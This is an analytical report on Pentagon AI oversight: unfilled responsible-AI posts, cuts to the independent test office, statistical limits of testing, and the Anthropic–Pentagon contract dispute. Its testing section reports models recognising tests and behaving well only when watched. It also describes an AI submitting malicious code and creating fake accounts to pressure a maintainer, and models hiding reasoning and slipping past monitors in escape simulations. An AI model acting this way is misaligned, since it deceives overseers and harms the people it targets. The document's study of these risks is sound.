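A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, one of them for an AI ethicist. As of February 2026, three were filled, a count that does not depend on the survey. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office was restructuring after its move.

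The 2022 plan was also behind schedule. In April 2026 the CDAO's records listed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts as incomplete, Oliverio reported. Some of the other 35 were easy, such as naming people to lead the other efforts, which was one of the first that officials completed.

The third finding concerns the Responsible AI Working Council, where officials from across the department discuss common problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During those months, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for instance, were setting up their own oversight and had trouble finding out how others did it. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter that says who does what or how often it must meet. The GAO warned that the meetings could stop again.

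Nine of the ten survey respondents had set up an oversight body or begun to, and seven expected continuous monitoring of their system's output after deployment. The other three did not know whether anyone would monitor it. Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

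Six respondents had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four had found none. The four may be the greater worry, although news reports treated the six as a bad sign. Tools that pick out targets are rarely simple enough to have no risks.

The GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and that the department address its shortage of responsible-AI staff. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email. It had carried out neither by October 22, though little time had passed. But an earlier GAO audit had already told the department to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025. Until the department defines that workforce, it will find it hard to measure the shortage.

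### Did demands for speed empty the posts?

With seven out of ten responsible-AI positions vacant, other work seems to be crowding out safety, but better pay elsewhere and the federal workforce cuts could also explain the vacancies. If the office's delivery teams were also missing 70 percent of their staff, the Pentagon would have a general hiring problem rather than one specific to safety.

In December 2025 Michael described a "recruiting binge" to rebuild the CDAO, and in January Hegseth ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers to fill AI jobs. But in February the CDAO's officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant responsible-AI posts because of restructuring. Restructuring evidently did not prevent the office from recruiting, so somebody had probably decided that other posts mattered more.

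The empty posts may have a more innocent explanation. The GAO lists two other CDAO branches that work on responsible AI, one on policy and one that collects lessons from across the department, and the services and agencies have their own staff for it. Managers in the middle of a reorganization might reasonably wait to fill posts until they know where the work belongs.

The council's lapse is weaker evidence than it seems that other work crowded out responsible AI. It began in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, so his strategy could not have caused it. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, but the two they named, guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, are also responsible-AI work. The team was so small that it had to choose between writing the guidance and holding meetings to discuss it.

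By a rough calculation, three people working 46 weeks a year have 138 weeks between them. If each project took one week, they could cover a little over a third of the 378 known projects. A full team of ten would have 460 weeks, enough for all of them. The division's main job is to provide tools and advice while others carry out the reviews, so nobody expects it to examine every project. But those reviewers need the tools, and a Marine Corps respondent told the GAO that the tools were not available on classified networks.

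### Responsible AI as military effectiveness

Defenders of responsible AI in the military tend to argue that it makes systems more effective, and seldom present it as a constraint. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that it "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Good testing shows operators what a system can and can't do, so they know when to trust it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues similarly for systems that stay within their intended use and don't behave erratically in the field.

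Daniels is right about most military AI today. A targeting system that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher kills civilians and also wastes missiles, and a pilot who has seen an AI assistant fail without warning will turn it off. Even a commander who cared only about winning would want these faults fixed.

The department's own version of the argument focuses more on adoption. CDAO officials said the responsible-AI division's task was to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Testing and streamlining can conflict, because the right response to a troubling test result may be a new barrier.

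GenAI.mil has also weakened the claim that the military needs responsible AI before people will adopt the technology. More than a million people started using chatbots within two months because the department offered them and the secretary told everyone to log in. If people will use a system even if no one has tested it thoroughly, an official who values testing only for the trust it creates has little reason to fund it. This doesn't undermine Daniels's argument, which is about whether the system works.

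Alignment research needs a further justification. Responsible-AI staff ask whether a system is lawful, does its job, and has someone monitoring it. Even a fully staffed division might never ask how the system would behave without monitoring. Ten excellent people would struggle to answer that question for models they did not build. An Air Force respondent complained to the GAO that contractors provided too little information about the data, algorithms and characteristics of their proprietary models.

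One argument for a Pentagon laboratory is that if the department trained its own model, it could give its researchers the training data, the weights and every earlier version. It would still have to hire those researchers. Harrigan's amendment would require alignment expertise on the CDAO's AGI staff, but the office has not managed to fill seven posts whose requirements were probably less demanding.

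Rules for an AGI program would also need a firmer basis than the responsible-AI tenets. The tenets are in a memo, and Czyz told NPR that they do not have the force of a department instruction. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements of that kind at its monthly meetings, but not requirements that Congress has written into law.

Congress could protect the alignment staff in a similar way, by making the laboratory's capability hiring depend on alignment hiring. Suppose the law authorized 50 alignment researchers and barred the laboratory from adding capability researchers whenever fewer than 40 of those posts (80 percent) were filled. With only 15 filled, the director would have to hire 25 more alignment researchers before adding any capability researchers. The director would have a reason to fill the posts, because vacancies would slow the capability work that superiors were asking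 about every month. But the director might be tempted to fill them with weak candidates, or with capability researchers under a new title, so someone outside the laboratory would need to check their qualifications.

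## The independent test office and what it could learn about an AGI

The Pentagon already has an independent test office that checks other people's work and reports the results to Congress. It has a legal right to see the department's records and four decades of practice at finding faults that developers missed, so it would be the obvious outside judge for an AGI program. But it has lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025, and its testers developed their methods on weapons, which cannot recognize when they are being tested, as an AGI might.

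### Why Congress wanted an outside tester

Congress created the test office in 1983 in response to weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). For example, American troops in Vietnam carried M16 rifles that jammed in combat, and the Army later ordered the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun despite its poor test results. The Senate backed the idea of a test office 91 to 5. In 1986, after unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, which checks whether a vehicle and its crew would survive being hit, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

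An operational test is closer to combat than a developer's own test. A developer might show that a rifle fires thousands of rounds on a clean range, while an operational tester gives it to tired infantry in the mud.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the president to choose a civilian director without regard to party, subject to Senate approval. The president can fire the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director may take concerns directly to the secretary or deputy secretary without anyone's permission, and is independent of the under secretary for research, who would probably be responsible for an AGI program. An earlier, stronger version of the law had the director report to the secretary "personally", but Congress removed that wording in 1993 and added the present right of direct communication a year later.

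A major weapon program normally begins with a small production run. The U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter sets several conditions before the department can go further:

- The director must approve the plan and budget for operational testing in writing before the tests begin.
- The contractor's employees must stay out of the tests, except in jobs they would also do in wartime.
- The director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
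- The defense committees in Congress must receive the same report that the secretary gets.

The secretary can order full production of a weapon immediately after reading in the report that it is ineffective. The department can also send a weapon into use before the report is finished, in which case the director must deliver the report as soon as practicable.

### A gun canceled and a ship bought anyway

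The Sergeant York gun was the new office's first big case. The office monitored realistic trials of it in 1985, and that August Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program, although it had already cost about $1.8 billion.

Most useful test findings are undramatic. According to testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, early, realistic tests exposed problems in the Marines' Amphibious Combat Vehicle. The program's managers had expected problems and set aside resources to fix them, and the vehicle later passed its main operational test.

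The Navy eventually bought 35 Littoral Combat Ships, despite the office's repeated warnings in the early 2010s that the ship was not expected to survive in a hostile combat environment. The Navy replied that it had designed a small, fast ship for less dangerous work. In 2023 it retired one that had served less than five years, but mostly because of mechanical trouble and an abandoned plan for hunting submarines, so the early retirement doesn't show that the testers were right about combat.

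The office's influence therefore depends on who reads its reports. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it will tell Congress if they don't. An AGI program would be much more secret than a ship, so the few cleared members of Congress who might read the report on it would have less help from outside experts and less public pressure behind them.

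### The order of May 27, 2025

Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and gave contracting officers seven days to end the office's contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions, which were slowing weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

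Salaries can account for only a small part of that figure. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Even at $250,000 each, abolishing 96 posts would save $24 million. Most of the savings would have to come from contractors and test programs.

The timing made some people suspect another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had helped trigger the cuts. If the sources were right, the office lost its staff partly for doing its job, but the order does not mention Golden Dome.

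Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". LaPlante objected that a program's managers and the people who built a weapon may not tell you whether you tested it properly.

A year later GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Each remaining staff member oversaw more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. The office lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that managed the data, the Institute for Defense Analyses, had been told to stop work. Staff also had less space where they could handle classified information, which would be a serious handicap in testing an AGI.

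The office has regained some of its posts and had 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, according to GAO. Land warfare had fallen from 19 posts to 4 and recovered only to 5, while the cyber unit had fallen from 10 to 5 and recovered to 9. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programs that left the list had finished testing or been canceled, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. But the list also no longer included the Army's new rifle, the kind of weapon that led Congress to create the office.

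Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the reorganization abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. It also reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million to oversee more of them. An AGI program would almost certainly use some kind of fast track. The director can still designate it a major program and oversee it, but would then have to find the staff.

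The GAO found no defective weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Its warning rests largely on interviews with the remaining staff. They had reason to be unhappy after losing most of their colleagues, but they were also in the best position to know what they no longer had time to check.

### What Congress did about it

Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law in December 2025. The secretary must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section list seven test activities that the secretary may not shrink before October 2027 without first sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. One is the Cyber Assessment Program. Its specialists may have the most relevant skills for testing an AGI, since they are used to looking for the damage a hostile intruder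 could do.

These provisions protect activities and budgets but do not restore the abolished posts. Congress also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing. That deadline passed in the spring of 2026, and the report had not arrived by May.

The office then became less open. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security, but it could do little to keep the reports secret because they had been public for years. POGO found the files still on the site, unlinked, in mid-August and published its own copies. On August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They attached 26 questions, including who had calculated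 the $300 million.

The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill contains a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor. The former deputies ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, and the reorganization gave their work to more junior staff. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 in July. By September it was heading for negotiations with the Senate, POGO reported.

### How the Pentagon tests AI today

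The test office's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and the office had less than six months to apply it before the cuts.

A different office, the research under secretary's staff, is responsible for tests during development. It published a separate guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, acknowledges that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging. The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that a good technical score may not correspond to good performance in the field.

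The law limits the test director to an advisory role in developmental testing. This is sensible for a ship or a rifle, because someone who has helped design a weapon is a worse judge of it. But it would keep the independent tester away from an AGI during training, when the system might first become dangerous. Until the system was ready for the field, the research under secretary would be in charge of both building and testing it.

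The law's main checkpoint, before full production, also comes too late for an AGI. Full production is a large and expensive step for a ship, but a laboratory can make a thousand copies of a trained model in an afternoon. Congress has ordered an alternative test path for software, which the department could use to move the checkpoint earlier.

Autonomous weapons go through a separate review under Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by studying the situation and deciding to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets, without a person approving each shot.

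Senior officials normally review such a weapon twice, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need, but the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the deputy to notify Congress within 30 days and explain why. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

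Requiring approval before development is a good idea that an AGI program could borrow. But the directive applies to weapons, and an AGI that wrote software, planned supply routes and advised a general might not count as one, even though it could do a great deal of harm.

Congress ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models in Section 1533 of the same NDAA, and this framework will set the broadest rules. The depth of each assessment will depend on the risk of the intended use. Congress left the department to set the passing scores, which is reasonable when models change so quickly.

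The schedule is harder to defend. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so staff could use a model for a year and replace it before anyone had to assess it. The CDAO leads the team writing the framework and is also responsible for getting people to use AI. An experimental AGI in a Pentagon laboratory would be exempt in any case.

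### Testing for a job and testing for misalignment

Most tests begin with a requirement. A command might ask for a system that summarizes intelligence reports without serious errors at least 95 percent of the time. If testers give it 1,000 reports and experts find no serious errors in 970 of the summaries, the system passes.

If the system also saved every password it came across in the reports to a file of its own, its summaries would be just as good as before. The testers wouldn't look for the file, because no requirement mentions passwords. They could add a requirement against saving passwords, but a capable system could misbehave in thousands of other ways, and the testers would have to think of each one first.

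The test office is better placed than this example suggests, because the law requires more than a comparison with the specification. The director must judge whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat, and can report anything else that seems relevant. Operational testers watch ordinary people use equipment for a long time, and they are good at noticing faults that designers missed, such as a hatch too small for a soldier in body armor. The same practice would help with an AI system whose faults show up in ordinary use.

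It would help less with a system that behaves well only when someone is watching.

### What 30,000 clean trials would establish

Testers could try to make up for this by running a huge number of trials, but the 3/*n* limit that applied to nuclear safety devices applies here too. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*.

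To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. Running that many trials is practical for software, though not for interceptors, which had 20 tests in 25 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, 30,000 day-long trials would take 30 days, which is all the time Hegseth allows before deployment.

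A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. If the department's staff gave the system a million tasks a day, it could fail 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were clumsy summaries, but not if they were attempts to disable a monitor.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and run 300 slight variations of each, they may learn little more than they would from 100 trials, which support a limit no lower than 3 percent.

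A system's ability to recognize tests does more damage to the results. If a system always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, only the trials it fails to recognize are informative.

| Share of trials the system recognizes | Failure rate in real use that 30,000 clean trials can rule out |
|---|---|
| None | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 90 percent | Above 1 in 1,000 |
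| 99 percent | Above 1 in 100 |
| All | None |

Running more trials helps in the middle rows but not in the last. And the testers would not know which row they were in.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

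The follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), is more informative than the incident. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This is a strong argument for the operational tester's approach, because the problem appeared only when the model could act, and a test made of questions would have given a reassuring result.

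Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and stated more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made them safer, or they may have become better at spotting the test, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

Testers could try to tell them apart by reading the model's written reasoning. But the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. Testers would therefore find it increasingly hard to estimate how many tests a model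 had recognized.

The July incident raises a second difficulty for the test office, because realistic tests can be dangerous. CNAS suggests adapting test safety rules for uncrewed systems, since a failed test puts fewer lives at risk when no crew is on board. That makes sense for a drone over an empty range, but an AGI connected to a real network might escape the test environment. A tester who suspected an AGI of hostile behavior would have good reason to keep it in a simulation, but the law doesn't accept an operational evaluation that rests entirely on simulation. It would be safer to begin in a sealed copy of a military network and move to live networks only after the system had behaved well, but a system might behave well in the copy in order to get out.

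### Is a weak tester better than none?

Private laboratories mostly choose who examines their systems. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 2026. METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

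METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic chose to share those examples, and another company might refuse.

The test director would not need permission to see the department's records and data, because the law grants access to any that the director considers necessary. In a Pentagon laboratory, these should include the training data, earlier versions of the model and the weights. Specialists could use the weights to look for internal signs that a model had recognized a test, although the methods are still new. Few private laboratories face an examiner with such rights, which is one of the better arguments for putting an AGI program in the department. This access would be much less useful if the department bought its models, because the company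 would then own the most important records.

Access would help the test office only if its staff could interpret what they found. METR and the British institute employ specialists in how models misbehave. The test office has 45 civilian posts for 173 programs, and it would have to recruit such specialists in the same market where the Pentagon has left most of its responsible-AI posts empty. It could hire outside experts on contract, as it did with the Institute for Defense Analyses, but the order of May 2025 showed how quickly a secretary can end such contracts.

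Money for the trials would be less of a problem, since the law makes each program pay for its own operational tests. If the director wanted 30,000 trials, the AGI program would have to provide the computing power. The director's staff are more vulnerable to cuts. Hegseth removed most of them without changing the office's legal powers, even though the law requires the director to have "sufficient" staff. Congress could instead require a specific number of AI testers and let them begin work before the first large training run.

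## The dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

A company that sells the Pentagon an AI system can refuse to allow certain uses, while an independent tester can only warn about the system. Anthropic refused some uses in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut the company out of military work. The lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of the argument public.

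The department and Anthropic had worked together well until then. In July 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to bring their models into the department's work. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret projects.

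### Policies, contracts and refusals

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's product. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. The policy works only as a promise, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude Gov to do and has no technical means of enforcing the policy.

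The contract terms the two sides sign can override the company's policy. If the contract allows "any lawful use", it sets no limits beyond the law.

A model trained to refuse certain requests does so regardless of the contract's terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

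Suppose an officer asks Claude Gov to build profiles of 10,000 Americans from phone records the government has bought. The usage policy forbids this, but Claude might do it anyway, and Anthropic would probably never know. A model trained to refuse would decline, but it might also decline a harmless request that looked similar. Under an "any lawful use" term, the officer would need only a lawyer's opinion that the profiles were legal.

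The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over whether their contract should include two prohibitions on military use of Claude. The prohibitions did not affect how Claude behaved, and they could not physically stop anyone from using it in prohibited ways.

### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Emil Michael, the research under secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft terms from December until early March. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

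Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

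On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. According to an undisputed account from an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

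Amodei refused two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and offered to help the department move to another supplier. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Hegseth could not have banned Claude and compelled Anthropic to supply it at the same time, though he could reasonably have thought that Claude was essential and its maker unreliable.

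At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, based on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

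The notice was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the notice covered only their direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other. It weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The courts also reached opposite final rulings.

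| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
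| Result | Struck down the designation on August 27 | Upheld the designation on September 25, by 2 to 1 |

Lin also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict more over the department's motives than over the statutes.

The judges also considered different ways Anthropic could affect a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the department has installed it. The department also tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers had by then stopped defending Michael's suggestion that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, was concerned with future versions, because Anthropic shapes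 each one through training and the department could not go on using old ones forever. Although the department controlled the model it had installed, over several years it would depend on what Anthropic trained next.

Michael's remaining worry was that a new model might contain a hidden change that the department's tests would miss. The worry is reasonable, because Pentagon testers lack reliable ways to find hidden behavior. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so changing suppliers would not remove the risk. Training a model in a Pentagon laboratory would not remove it either, because a model can acquire goals that nobody meant to give it. The risk Michael described in his memo is a decent argument for alignment research, but he used it to argue against Anthropic alone.

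Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the 2018 law covers deceptive acts, and a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not deceiving anyone. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation, which the ruling upheld, remains in force unless the court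 reverses itself.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The military used Claude in the war with Iran while its leaders were trying to get rid of it. It paired Claude with the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. The two systems analyzed classified satellite and surveillance data as it came in, suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. This account comes from the *Washington Post*, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026), and gives no figures for how many suggestions officers accepted or how many were wrong.

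Hegseth told senators in April that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If that is true, the targeting work probably did not breach either of Anthropic's prohibitions, since they did not bar Claude from advising the people who made those decisions.

How much those people decide depends on how long they have. Suppose Claude suggests 300 targets in a day and three officers each spend ten hours reviewing them, which gives them six minutes for each target. If it suggests 3,000, they have 36 seconds. A person makes the decision in both cases, but in the second they can do little more than trust the machine. Anthropic's prohibition would not have covered the second case, so it was a narrower safeguard than it appeared in the public argument.

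### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's ban. The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. He later apologized for the message's tone. A company can in principle sign a contract that allows any lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses some requests, though the Pentagon would probably object once it noticed.

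On May 1 the department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle had agreed to let it use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Claude had previously been the only AI model of its kind that the department allowed on those networks. Michael was surely right when he said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind.

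Michael also said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5, about a month after the 180 days ran out, according to a BBC story published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells the software in question, so he would be unlikely to report problems with the change.

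Still, the department took only about seven months to replace a model it was using in a war, after needing 66 months to get a cloud contract working. One company's refusal cannot prevent a military use for long if its rivals will allow it.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions should be democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's managers. Elected and appointed officials, bound by law, decide which targets a bomber may attack, and the aircraft's maker has no say in that choice.

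The practical argument is also strong. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer, since a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's permission. Katsas took this kind of danger seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. If eight suppliers each insisted on two prohibitions, officers would also have to remember up to 16 rules and know which model their software was using.

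The Pentagon weakened this argument by saying that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It could still object to the limits in principle, but it is hard to see how a ban on things it did not plan to do endangered troops. What counts as "lawful" can also change, because the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons is in a department directive, which the secretary can rewrite.

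Anthropic had separate arguments for its two prohibitions. On weapons, Amodei wrote that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. His warning is worth hearing because a manufacturer often knows a product's faults better than the customer does. But a military sometimes has good reason to accept the risk anyway, and a manufacturer can warn about a use without prohibiting it.

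On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, it could learn only as much from them as its analysts had time to read. If an analyst needed eight hours to profile one person, a million profiles would take 4,000 analysts a full year. An AI system could do the same work with hardly any analysts, and Congress has never had to decide whether to allow that.

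Amodei's facts are persuasive here, but they mostly show that Congress should act. It is more natural for a software company to judge whether its software works than to decide what the law should allow. Anthropic can reply that it doesn't have to supply the tool while Congress decides.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Lin noted that nobody disputed this. Ending the contract would have kept decisions about military uses with public officials and left Anthropic free to decline them. Katsas's reason for going further was that contractors had built Claude into their own work, and checking every use would have been slow and uncertain. That could justify removing Claude from military systems but not telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule otherwise.

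### If the Pentagon owned the developer

If the department had owned the laboratory that trained Claude, no outside party could have refused to remove the restrictions. Researchers could have resigned or protested, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. But the laboratory's director would have reported, through one or two other officials, to the secretary who wanted the restrictions removed. The argument over autonomous weapons would probably have taken place in classified memos.

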